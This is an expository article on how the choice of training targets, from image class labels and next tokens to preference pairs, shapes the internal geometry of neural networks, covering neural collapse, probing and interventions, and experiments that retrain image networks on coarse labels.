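# How the choice of training labels shapes internal representations in language models, from class labels to human preferences

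## Labels, training objectives and internal representations

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer does a simple calculation on the numbers it receives, using weights learned in training rather than set by a programmer. The network therefore produces a new list of numbers describing the input at every layer between input and output. Researchers call such a list a representation, a hidden state or an activation.

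During training, each input comes with a target. A photograph of a Labrador might have the target "Labrador", "dog" or "animal", and a network could learn any of these correct labels from the same photographs. Training only on "animal" does not obviously require the network to distinguish Labradors from cats, so its hidden states may not separate them. How much the choice of target shapes hidden states matters for language models because developers finish training them on judgements about which of two answers is better. These judgements might build new distinctions into a model, or they might only change how strongly it relies on distinctions it learned earlier from ordinary text.

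### Points, distances and directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, that is, one list of numbers, for each token at each layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks from within, write the vector at layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

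$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is what layer $k$ adds by bringing in information from other tokens, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is what the layer adds by further transforming the token's own vector. The same token therefore has a different representation at each layer, so a claim about "the model's representation" of something is incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

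Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries. Two are enough to see the idea, because two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. Suppose two networks represent a cat, a dog, a car and a truck like this:

| Input | Kind-first layout | Size-first layout |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| dog | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| car | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) |
| truck | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) |

In both layouts the first number separates animals from vehicles and the second separates small things from large ones, but the distances differ. The cat lies 2 units from the dog and 6 from the car in the kind-first layout, and these distances are swapped in the size-first layout. Representational geometry is the pattern of distances, angles and directions among a network's representations.

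A category can appear in the geometry both as a cluster of nearby points and as a direction. In the kind-first layout, the average of the animals minus the average of the vehicles is (6, 0), and adding that to the car's position gives the cat's. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode concepts as directions of this kind. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. There are known exceptions, and *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites work on concepts that need several dimensions at once. Where the hypothesis holds, the directions can also be arranged systematically relative to one another. In the table, the step from cat to dog is at right angles to the step from vehicles to animals. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), an earlier review, describes a similar pattern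 in large language models, where hierarchically related concepts are at right angles and simple categories such as mammal and bird form simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents).

### What counts as a label

A label here means any target that training pushes the model's output towards. It may be an image class, the next token of a text, an example answer to imitate, or a person's choice between two answers. The objective, or loss, is the formula that measures how far the output is from the label. Training repeatedly computes the output and the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss.

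During training, the label is used only at the output, and hidden states change because the output depends on them. A classifier computes one score per class by multiplying its last hidden state by a weight matrix, so the most direct way to give two photographs the same scores is to give them the same last hidden state. In the limit, this produces neural collapse, a state late in training in which all examples with the same label have the same last hidden state.

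Labels differ in how much information they can give a network. A choice among $K$ classes carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) applies this measure to image labels. The limit is just under ten bits per image for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and one bit for "animal or vehicle". A preference between two answers also carries at most one bit, even when the answers run to hundreds of words. Labels with the same number of bits can differ in content. "Animal or vehicle" and "small or large" are both one-bit labels, but training on them would favor opposite layouts in the table above.

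Next-token prediction uses labels taken from the text itself. Given the text "the cat sat on the mat", a developer shows the network "the cat sat on the" and uses "mat" as the target. The field calls this self-supervised training because nobody has to annotate the data. In the loss, "mat" is a class like any other, one of many thousands in the vocabulary. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) applies this view to hidden states, grouping them by the token that follows and computing a mean for each group.

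Unlike an ImageNet photograph, which has a single correct class, the same words can continue in several ways. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) therefore groups all occurrences of a context and labels it with the proportion of times each token comes next. If "the cat sat on the" occurs ten times, seven times before "mat" and three times before "rug", its label is 0.7 for "mat", 0.3 for "rug" and zero for every other token.

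Soft labels, such as the probabilities of the words that can follow a context, can overlap, and this overlap can shape a model's representations. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, trained a model on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". Contexts such as "grows roots" and "has green leaves" allow many of the same next words, so their labels overlap. After training, the representations of plant words and contexts lay on one side of the space and those of animal words and contexts on the other, although no label named plants or animals. The dataset is tiny and simplified for display, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its strength in a real corpus. Ordinary class labels don't overlap, so "cat" is as different from "dog" as it is from "truck" when they are used as targets.

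### From base model to assistant

Developers train a modern language model in stages, and the target changes from stage to stage. In the first stage, pretraining, the target is the next token in a very large body of text. This stage produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that a base model continues text instead of answering. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because one question often follows another in documents.

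In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model on prompts paired with responses that somebody selected as worth imitating. The text differs from pretraining, but the objective hardly changes. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which documents one open training recipe, lists next-token loss for this stage too.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers instead of a single correct text. Each preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this is practical because a rater can often tell which answer is safer or more helpful without being able to write the ideal one. However, the label does not include the rater's reasons. In Zhao's example, a rater prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits an important caveat. The pair records that choice but not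 how much the rater valued caution or brevity, and a model could fit the label by tracking either a medical property of the answer or its tone.

Developers train models on preference pairs in two main ways. The older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from the fine-tuned model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model generates several answers to a prompt, people rank or compare them, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. The usual statistical model converts the gap between two scores into the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 means about 88 per cent. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a reward score is not an absolute grade. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring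 answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following system, whose answers people preferred to those of much larger base models.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a newer method, trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

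Many training recipes add a final stage, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program labels each output as a pass or a fail. For example, the program may check whether a mathematical answer matches the reference answer or whether code passes its tests.

The labels in preference training often don't come from humans. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the DPO data of OLMo 3, an openly documented model family. In 125,000 of its pairs, the chosen answer comes from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller sibling, Qwen3-0.6B. No one compared the two answers, so the label only indicates which one the larger model wrote. GPT-4.1 judged the answers in another part of the data.

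### Tools for measuring a representation

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. On the four points above, a probe that reads only the sign of the first number separates animals from vehicles without error in both layouts, so a perfect score does not distinguish between them. A probe can also score well because of its own flexibility. The standard check, which Barez and colleagues recommend, is to train a second probe on random labels and measure how much better the original probe does.

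Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the points vary most and ranks them by their share of the variance. The layouts differ on this measure, with the animal–vehicle direction accounting for 90 per cent of the variance in the kind-first layout and 10 per cent in the size-first layout.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by measuring the dissimilarity between every pair of inputs in each system and correlating the two sets of measurements, usually by rank. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains, the result depends only on the pattern of dissimilarities, not on the coordinates, so RSA can compare a network with one of a different size or with brain recordings. For the two layouts, the rank correlation is 0.5 using ordinary distance. Cat–truck and dog–car are the most distant pairs in both, but the closest pairs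 differ.

A sparse autoencoder represents each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and try to name them from the inputs that activate them. A crosscoder learns a shared dictionary for two models. When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, a feature active only in the fine-tuned model is a candidate for something fine-tuning added. Barez and colleagues warn that such candidates include false positives. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, and current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. This makes it hard to tell whether training created a category or moved an existing one, which is the question here.

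With all of these tools the researcher only observes. An intervention changes the hidden state and records what happens to the output. One kind deletes a direction $w$ from a hidden state $h$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Deleting the animal–vehicle direction from the kind-first layout moves both the cat and the car to (0, −1). If the network's answers about animals then get worse, it was using that direction. Activation patching, another type of intervention, copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and measures how much of the original behaviour returns. Steering adds a direction to the hidden state and checks whether the output changes predictably.

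### Decodable and causal

A property is decodable if a probe can read it from the hidden state. It is causal if changing it in the hidden state changes what the model does. A decodable property need not be causal, because training does not necessarily remove information that the model doesn't use. A property can also be decodable only because it is correlated with something else. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category. If the hidden state identifies the word, the probe can infer "noun" from the word, whether or not the model represents nouns as a group.

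Probes can decode information that a model's prediction does not depend on, and they can miss information that it does depend on. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both cases in vision transformers that count objects. At the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but patching those vectors no longer affected the prediction. At middle layers, patching flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little of the count. In a related result on sparse-autoencoder features, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing features used by both the probe and the model flipped the model's output substantially more than removing the same number of features used only by the probe.

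Interventions have limits too. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may encode a property in several places, so that deleting one copy changes nothing even though the model uses the property. An intervention can also affect more than its target, since deleting a direction from a hidden state removes anything else encoded along it.

A property can be present in a representation without organizing its geometry. Both layouts of the table include what kind of thing each item is, but only one is organized by kind. A label could change which property organizes a representation without adding or removing information, and a study that used only probes would miss the change.

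### Do labels create categories or select them?

Labels may create the categories that a network represents. On this view, a network separates animals from vehicles because its training targets required it, and distinctions that no target rewards should be faint or missing. Another view is that labels select among categories already in the data. Cats look more like dogs than like trucks, and words for plants appear in similar sentences. Almost any training would then pick up such groupings, and the labels would determine which ones dominate the geometry of the representations and affect the output.

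In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's work, plants and animals formed separate clusters without category labels. This is evidence against the strict form of the view that labels create the categories in a model's representations, but not against a looser form. The next-token labels overlapped in the same pattern that separates plants from animals, so one could say that they contained the categories without naming them.

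Mehta and Bonner took AlexNet, an image network already trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and used the first two principal components of its representations to split the images into four broad classes. In a projection of AlexNet's hidden states, these classes overlapped. They were present by construction but did not organize the space. A new network of similar design, trained from scratch on the four labels alone, placed the classes in separate regions. This looks like selection, because the labels brought out groupings that an existing network already held. It also looks a little like creation, because the new geometry was not just a coarser version of the old one. AlexNet had itself learned from labels, so the comparison cannot show that the four classes were in the photographs before any labelling.

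Preference labels could create the distinction between better and worse responses, or select a distinction the base model already represents. Probing the model's hidden states before and after preference training can help test which happens. If the labels create the distinction, a probe should fail to find it in the base model and succeed after training. If they select it, the probe should already succeed on the base model, and training should change how much of the representation space the distinction takes up or how strongly it affects the output.

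## What theory predicts about labels and geometry

The strictest prediction about labels and geometry comes from neural collapse. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described it in 2020 in image classifiers that no longer made errors on their training images. Once a network has collapsed, the labels alone determine where every class lies.

### Neural collapse

*Linguistic Collapse* lists four properties of a collapsed network. Within each class, the last-layer hidden states shrink to their mean. The class means lie equally far from their common centre, with the same angle between every pair. The weight vector used to score each class points in the same direction as that class's mean. As a result, the classifier gives each input the label of the nearest mean.

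For $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, measured from the centre, approaches

$$\cos(\mu_j, \mu_k) = -\frac{1}{K-1}, \qquad j \neq k.$$

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. Under collapse, the $K$ class means have equal lengths and every pair has the same cosine $c$. The means add up to zero because they are measured from their own average. If they are scaled to length 1, the squared length of their sum is $K + K(K-1)c$, and setting this to zero gives $c = -1/(K-1)$. The average cosine among $K$ vectors of length 1 can never be lower than this, because a squared length can't be negative. Collapse therefore puts the classes as far apart as they can all be at once. Two classes lie at opposite ends of a line, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.

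Take photographs of cats, dogs, cars and trucks, in equal numbers. A fully collapsed network would show these cosines under three sets of labels:

| Pair | Four labels | Animal or vehicle | Small or large |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | −1/3 | 1 | −1 |
| cat and car | −1/3 | −1 | 1 |
| cat and truck | −1/3 | −1 | −1 |

With four labels, "cat", "dog", "car" and "truck", the network's last layer places cats exactly as far from dogs as from trucks. It keeps the four classes apart but retains no information about which two are animals. With the labels "animal" and "vehicle", cats and dogs merge into one point, and cars and trucks merge into another on the opposite side. The labels "small" and "large" also produce two opposite points, but cats now share a point with cars. A random split into two equal groups of photographs would produce the same shape.

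This is the strict form of the view that labels create categories, and it is a stronger claim than one about which property dominates. In the kind-first layout of the previous section, the cat and the dog were still 2 units apart, so a probe could separate them. After collapse under the labels "animal" and "vehicle", the distance is zero, so no probe on the last layer could tell them apart.

For neural collapse to occur, the number of classes can be at most one more than the number of dimensions in the hidden state, or the symmetric shape won't fit. Every class also needs the same number of examples, near-identical inputs need the same label, and training has to continue well after the model labels every training example correctly.

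### The assumption of free features

The labels determine everything in this account because the standard theory, called the unconstrained features model, makes the simplifying assumption that each hidden state is a free variable. Theorists then work out which values give the lowest loss. A real network has to compute each hidden state from the pixels of a photograph, using the same weights for every photograph. The pixels don't appear in the theory's calculation, so it makes no difference to the result that a cat looks more like a dog than like a truck.

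*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) argues that the theory assumes, rather than shows, that the input is irrelevant. The usual defence of this assumption is that a sufficiently large network can produce almost any arrangement of hidden states, which theorists have made rigorous in some settings. The paper notes that extensions of the theory have the same limitation. For instance, when some classes have more examples than others, the predicted angles become unequal but still depend only on the labels and their frequencies. The paper also cites experiments on small photographs in which the hidden states of trained classifiers did reflect how the classes were related.

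The free-features model is probably best read as describing the direction in which labels push a network's representations. It leaves out the inputs, the architecture and the length of training, which all affect how far a particular network moves in that direction.

### Inputs near a category boundary

Neural collapse also assumes that every input clearly belongs to one class, but some handwritten digits are halfway between a 4 and a 9. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, analyze how training on category labels affects such inputs. They treat the last hidden layer as a slightly noisy signal from which the output layer has to recover the category. They show that minimizing the average cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, requires maximizing the mutual information between the categories and the activity of that layer. Mutual information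 measures, in bits, how much the activity reveals about the category.

They then assume that the inputs vary along only a few underlying dimensions and that the noise is low, as it effectively is in a very wide layer. Under these conditions, maximizing the mutual information means matching two measures of sensitivity. The categorical Fisher information measures how quickly the category probabilities change when the input changes slightly. For inputs that vary along a single dimension $x$ it is

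$$F_{\mathrm{cat}}(x) = \sum_y \frac{P'(y \mid x)^2}{P(y \mid x)},$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that input $x$ belongs to category $y$ and $P'$ is its rate of change along $x$. The neural Fisher information measures how much the layer's activity changes over the same small step, relative to the noise.

Suppose a 4 changes gradually into a 9, and the probability $P$ that the shape is a 9 rises along an S-shaped logistic curve. The categorical Fisher information is then $P(1-P)$, in suitable units. It is 0.25 where the two digits are equally likely and about 0.01 where the shape is 99 per cent likely to be a 9. Training should therefore stretch the space of hidden states near the boundary and compress it well inside each category. Noise does the most harm at the boundary, where a small disturbance can change the answer. Psychologists call the equivalent pattern in people categorical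 perception. People distinguish two similar stimuli more easily when a category boundary separates them.

*Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning* (2023) reports a test on a series of images running from a 4 to a 9. Averaged over ten trained networks, the neural Fisher information was greatest around the boundary between the digits. The two measures need not match exactly, however. According to *Categorical Perception* (2020), strict proportionality is the best solution only under some constraints on the network. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also found that the peak lies exactly on the boundary when the categories have the same spread, and that it is otherwise displaced, usually by a small amount.

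In this result, unlike in collapse, differences within a category shrink but do not vanish. The result also shows how changing the labels could affect a network's sensitivity to a continuous property. For example, a series of images that turns a cat into a dog crosses no category boundary if the labels are "animal" and "vehicle", so training should compress it. Training should instead stretch the middle of the same series if "cat" and "dog" are separate labels, because the series then crosses a boundary. However, the theory describes a network that has adapted to the whole distribution of inputs, not one that has learned from a limited sample.

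### Coarse and fine labels

Neural collapse predicts that a network trained on the labels "cat" and "dog" will discard the difference between a poodle and a Labrador. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why the network might never learn that difference properly. Its theory includes the structure of the input, which the free-features model leaves out, but it models inputs in a very stylized way.

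In this data model, an image is a set of patches. There are two broad classes, such as cat and dog, and each contains several subclasses, such as breeds. In an easy example, some patches show a common feature shared by the whole broad class, like the shape of a dog's ears, about as many show a feature specific to one subclass, like a poodle's curly coat, and the rest are noise. A hard example lacks the common feature, as in a close-up of fur, and also contains faint traces of the other class's common feature and one very noisy patch.

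The mechanism depends on how often each feature appears. At the start of training, random weights make a few neurons respond slightly to each feature, about equally for common and subclass features. Suppose the training set has 1,000 photographs of dogs, 100 from each of ten breeds, and the same ear shape appears in all 1,000 but a curly coat in only 100. With the label "dog", each training step strengthens the neurons that detect the ears about ten times as much as those that detect the coat. Once the ear detectors are strong enough to classify the photographs, the loss is close to zero and the updates become tiny, so the coat detectors remain about ten times weaker.

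Both features appear in all 100 photographs labeled "poodle". Their detectors grow at similar rates, and the network learns both.

Hong and colleagues formalize this in two theorems. A network trained on coarse labels makes almost no errors on easy test images, but its error rate on hard ones stays above a fixed level for any practical length of training. Training the same network on fine labels, then using it only to classify images as cat or dog, brings the error rate close to zero on both easy and hard images.

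The proofs rely on several assumptions:

- All the features have equal strength and are at right angles to one another.
- The network has two layers, and only the first one learns.
- The labels are correct, and the training set contains no hard examples.
- The number of subclasses is large enough for each subclass feature to be rare, but small compared with the dimension of the patches.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that training only on easy examples exaggerates the effect. A real collection of photographs would include a few close-ups of fur, which could lead a network to learn something about coats even if every label were "dog" or "cat".

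The theorems also concern the network's outputs, and a network trained on coarse labels still responds weakly to subclass features. A probe might read the breed from a response too faint to affect the classification. The theory therefore predicts that, under coarse labels, finer distinctions take up very little of the representation space, though a probe could still recover them fairly well.

Their experiments with real photographs measure accuracy on a later task, which is indirect evidence about hidden states. They pretrained image networks at different levels of a label hierarchy, then fine-tuned them to sort the plants and animals in iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs, into 11 broad groups. Finer biological labels reduced errors up to about 1,000 classes. Beyond that the benefit shrank, and giving every photograph its own label was harmful. Randomly assigned classes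 did worst of the alternatives. Classes that a clustering algorithm found inside each of the 11 groups worked better than clusters that could cross group lines.

In a second experiment, they varied the labels of ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, and tested the networks on ordinary ImageNet. Accuracy rose with the number of pretraining classes. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that with only about 1,000 pretraining classes, a network trained on roughly ten times as many images did hardly better than one trained on ordinary ImageNet alone, so the extra images helped little without finer labels.

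### Next tokens as labels

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* extends the free-features approach to next-token labels. Its central result is that, late in training, the similarity between the representations of two contexts depends on which words can follow each context, but not on how often they do.

This small example has a vocabulary of four words. Each row gives the proportion of times each word follows the context.

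| Context | mat | rug | chair | sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on the | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| the dog lay on the | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| the guest sank into the | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Replacing every number above zero with 1 and then subtracting each row's average predicts the geometry. The cat and dog rows both become (½, ½, −½, −½), and the guest row becomes (−½, −½, ½, ½). The cat and dog contexts therefore have a cosine of 1, and each has a cosine of −1 with the guest context. A fourth context that allowed "rug" and "chair" would become (−½, ½, ½, −½), at right angles to the other three. This calculation usually only approximates the full solution, but *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* proves it exact under a condition that the example meets.

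The model must still give "mat" a probability of 0.7 in the cat context and 0.2 in the dog context. It can do this because its next-word scores have two components. The first separates the words that can follow from those that can't, and it grows without limit as training continues. The second sets the proportions among the possible words, and it settles at a finite size. In the cat context, the score for "mat" has to exceed the score for "rug" by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. In the dog context, it has to be about 1.39 lower than the score for "rug". These gaps stay fixed while the first component grows, so the angle between the two hidden states shrinks towards zero.

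If every context allowed exactly one next word, and every word followed at least one context, the calculation would give the symmetric shape of neural collapse. In this theory, overlap between labels makes a richer geometry possible, as when Zhao and Thrampoulidis's model separated plants from animals.

The prediction rests on the demanding assumptions that hidden states are again free variables, that they have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has words, and that training continues until the loss can't fall any further. The main experiment used a four-layer transformer with 128-entry hidden states, and simplified children's stories with a 104-word vocabulary and about 400 distinct contexts. The similarities between the transformer's hidden states closely resembled the predicted ones. A 12-layer model trained on 100 stories showed a similar pattern.

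In the limit, a word that follows a context once in a real corpus, perhaps as a misprint, counts as much as one that follows it a thousand times. These frequencies would still affect a model that stopped training earlier.

### How far language models collapse

*Linguistic Collapse* explains how ordinary language modelling breaks all four conditions for neural collapse. Vocabularies have many more tokens than hidden states have dimensions, with about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 and 128,000 in Llama 3.1. Some tokens are far more common than others. Identical contexts can have different labels. For example, over half of the sequences in TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories, begin "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. Finally, developers rarely train a model for more than a few passes over its data, well short of the point where collapse normally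 appears.

*Linguistic Collapse* tested how much of the pattern survives by training 230 transformers on TinyStories, varying width, depth and length of training. The models had between 3.4 million and 205 million weights, and the data contained 29,233 different tokens. In larger models and with more training, the hidden states that preceded the same token were closer together, relative to their distance from those that preceded other tokens. Width had a larger effect than depth. The predictions of larger models also matched more often those of a simple rule that picks the token whose mean hidden state is nearest.

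The symmetric arrangement did not appear, and it could not have, because the models had 29,233 classes and at most 1,024 dimensions. As the models grew, the class means did spread more evenly over the surface of a sphere, which is the closest available substitute. However, the cosines between pairs of means became more uneven with scale, though their average fell. The paper suggests that the remaining similarity may be concentrating in particular pairs of tokens. This could come from shared contexts or from crowding so many classes into so few dimensions. The alignment between each token's mean and its output weights did not develop with scale.

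Partial collapse went with better prediction of unseen text. Larger models show more collapse and also predict better, so the study also compared 21 copies of one small architecture that differed only in the order of their training data. Even among these, the evenness of the class means and the agreement with the nearest-mean rule each accounted for about 49 per cent of the variation in validation loss, while the tightness of the clusters accounted for 19 per cent. These are correlations in one small model after a single pass over the data. Even the largest model in the study is tiny by current standards, and none had instruction or preference training. The evidence suggests that training on labels moves real language models some way towards collapse, at least when the models are small.

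### Geometry early and late in training

The theory of shared next words has trouble explaining why language models represent similarities between long contexts with different next words. A context of a thousand words will almost never occur twice, so its label is usually a single next word. Such labels don't overlap, so collapse theory predicts that the model's representations will preserve no similarity between contexts with different next words.

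Zhao and colleagues investigated this in artificial languages where they knew every similarity in advance. The simplest has 800 inputs of three tokens each: a unique identification number, a colour and a shape. Two colours and four shapes combine into eight labels, such as "red circle", with 100 inputs each. The colour token for a red input is "dark red", "light red" or "medium red", never "red" itself, and each shape also comes in three versions. The network is trained only to predict the label, and the targets for "red circle" and "red square" are no more alike than those for "red circle" and "blue star".

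They trained transformers of one to eight layers, with hidden states of 4 to 64 entries, for 10,000 passes over the data. During training, they used RSA to compare the similarities among the last-layer hidden states with two reference tables. One table scores each pair of inputs from 0 to 2 by the number of attributes (colour and shape) they share. The other gives 1 to pairs with the same label and 0 to the rest.

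The geometry first reflected shared attributes. After about 30 passes, red circles lay closer to red squares than to blue stars, and in some models the correlation with the attribute table was close to 1. Later this graded structure faded and the correlation with the label-only table rose. Because inputs with the same label also share both attributes, clustering by label could have produced some of the early correlation. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels, and the correlation with the attribute table still rose and then fell.

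Larger models followed the attributes more closely early on and came closer to full collapse at the end. This rules out limited capacity as the reason networks group similar inputs. The label-only pattern was generally strongest near the output, while earlier and middle layers could keep the attribute structure after the last layer had largely lost it.

Two more elaborate languages gave broadly similar results. In the first, the subject and verb of a simple sentence together determined the category of its object, with ten categories of each and some verb categories much more common than others. In the second, nested brackets determined which word was relevant, instead of a fixed position. The attribute structure in this second language peaked later and remained faintly visible at the end, particularly in narrow models. Width had more effect than depth in both languages.

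A simpler model explains why the attributes come first. It gives each input token a vector, adds up the vectors of an input, scales the sum to length 1 and classifies the result. When training adjusts the vector for "red" because of a red circle, it also moves every red square and red star, since their sums include the same vector. Zhao and colleagues prove that the first training step, from a nearly neutral start, moves the inputs approximately in proportion to the columns of

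$$W\,(I + m\,B^{\top}B).$$

There is one column for each label, and $m$ is the number of inputs per label. The entries of $B^{\top}B$ count the attributes that two labels share, $I$ comes from the identification numbers, and $W$ contains the directions of the fully collapsed arrangement. With five inputs per label, as in one of their simulations, the formula gives these cosines between the movements of inputs with different labels:

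| What the two inputs share | First step | Full collapse |
|---|---|---|
| colour only | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| shape only | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| neither | −0.70 | −0.14 |

Colour has more effect than shape because each colour occurs in four of the eight labels and each shape in two. The labels themselves contain none of these differences.

The differences disappear later because each input also has its own identification number. By adjusting that number's vector, training can eventually put the input anywhere, which restores the assumption of free features. Zhao and colleagues prove that the best possible solution is then the collapsed one. Their result depends on scaling the sums to length 1, which approximates a normalization step in transformers. Without the scaling, the model keeps its attribute structure even at the end of training, so what survives depends on the architecture as well as the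 labels.

The early geometry comes from both the labels and the inputs. To an untrained network, "dark red" and "light red" are arbitrary symbols, and the only evidence that they belong together is that swapping one for the other never changes the label. A red circle and a red square, however, are similar because they share tokens. Asking whether labels create categories or select them therefore seems too simple. Because colour and shape together determine the label, the experiment does not test whether a network trained to name only the colour would represent shape, even briefly.

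These results are hard to apply to a real language model. The artificial networks saw the same inputs 10,000 times, while a large model mostly sees fresh text. That might leave a large model in the early phase, with its attribute structure intact, but Zhao and colleagues treat this as an open question. Real training also includes many short contexts, because the opening words of a document may occur thousands of times with different continuations. The overlapping labels of those contexts could help build the structure that longer contexts then use, or they could be too few to matter. The method also relies on a complete table of similarities. Researchers can draw one up for eight coloured shapes, but nobody has one for English, where grammar, topic, tone and reference all affect which contexts are alike.

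## Experiments that keep the images and change the labels

Pretrained networks usually differ in their training images, architecture and training recipe as well as their labels, so any of these could cause a difference between their hidden states. A cleaner experiment trains several networks from random weights with the same images, architecture and recipe, and changes only the labels. Repeating the training from other random weights shows how much the hidden states vary by chance, and any larger difference comes from the labels.

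Photographs suit this design because a researcher can relabel a photograph without altering it. When a language model trains on ordinary text, the label is the next token, so changing the label also changes the text. Even with photographs, the design doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the labels. Telling two classes apart is easier than telling 1,000 apart, so networks trained on different labels may be at different stages of learning when training stops.

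### Cutting ImageNet into a few classes

Mehta and Bonner wanted sets of labels that varied in coarseness but still followed the structure of the images. They used a trained source network to compute a representation of each of 1.26 million ImageNet photographs. Splitting the photographs at the median of the representations' first principal component made two classes. Splitting again at the median of the second component made four, and six splits made 64.

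With three cuts, each photograph gets a three-digit code. A photograph above the median on the first and third components and below it on the second has the code 101. Photographs with the same code form a class, which gives eight classes. The new network learns the eight codes as unrelated targets, so the labels don't indicate that 101 has more in common with 100 than with 010.

Some of the components are easy to interpret. One source network was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Its first component separates natural objects from manufactured ones, and its second has big cats at one extreme and fruit on branches at the other. The first component of AlexNet, another source network, runs from colourful natural scenes to grey manufactured objects.

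Mehta and Bonner took the labels from the source network and trained new networks on them from scratch, using about a million of the photographs and 20 passes over the data. They trained three networks for each set of labels. Their main architecture resembled AlexNet, with five layers that detect local patterns followed by two that combine information from the whole image. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on the original 1,000 labels, changing only the size of the output layer.

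### Eight classes against a thousand

Mehta and Bonner used RSA to compare the networks with three sets of biological data:

- Brain scans (fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity) of eight people looking at natural scenes.
- Electrode recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques looking at objects.
- About 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people, who each saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. Earlier researchers had condensed these judgements into 66 numbers for each of 1,854 objects.

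For each comparison, one set of images determined which layer of a network matched the data best, and a separate set determined its score.

In both species, networks trained on as few as eight classes resembled higher visual cortex at least as closely as the 1,000-class network did. Training made little difference to how closely networks resembled early visual cortex, which responds to simple local features, and an untrained network best matched the macaques' primary visual cortex.

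The coarse networks did clearly better on the human judgements. A network trained on eight classes derived from CLIP scored higher than every ready-made network in the comparison, including CLIP, although Mehta and Bonner did not test those differences statistically. Coarse networks trained on 10,000 photographs, about 1 per cent of the training set, still beat the 1,000-class network trained on all of it. The general pattern also held in three newer architectures, with one network per condition.

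However, the odd-one-out data mostly test broad distinctions. Three objects drawn at random from 1,854 are more likely to be as different as a gorilla, an engine and some asparagus than to be three similar animals. Mehta and Bonner scored each object separately, and 82 per cent of the objects fitted the human data better in the eight-class network than in the 1,000-class one. But each object's score depends on its distances to all the other objects, most of which are very different from it, so a network could score well while representing the differences among similar animals badly.

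The advantage also depends on how the hidden states are compared with the fMRI responses. RSA uses the distances between hidden states as they are. Mehta and Bonner also fitted linear models that could give more weight to some parts of a hidden state when predicting the responses. On this measure, the coarse networks came close to the 1,000-class network at eight classes and matched it by 32. The 1,000-class network therefore seems to contain much of the same information about what the brain responds to, but that information has less influence on the distances between its hidden states.

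### What the coarse labels have to contain

Training on a small number of classes does not by itself make a network resemble higher visual cortex more closely. Mehta and Bonner also made labels by applying the same procedure to raw pixels, with each photograph shrunk to 64 by 64. These labels group images by properties such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on them resembled higher visual cortex less than an untrained network did, even though the labels had the same number of classes as the successful ones.

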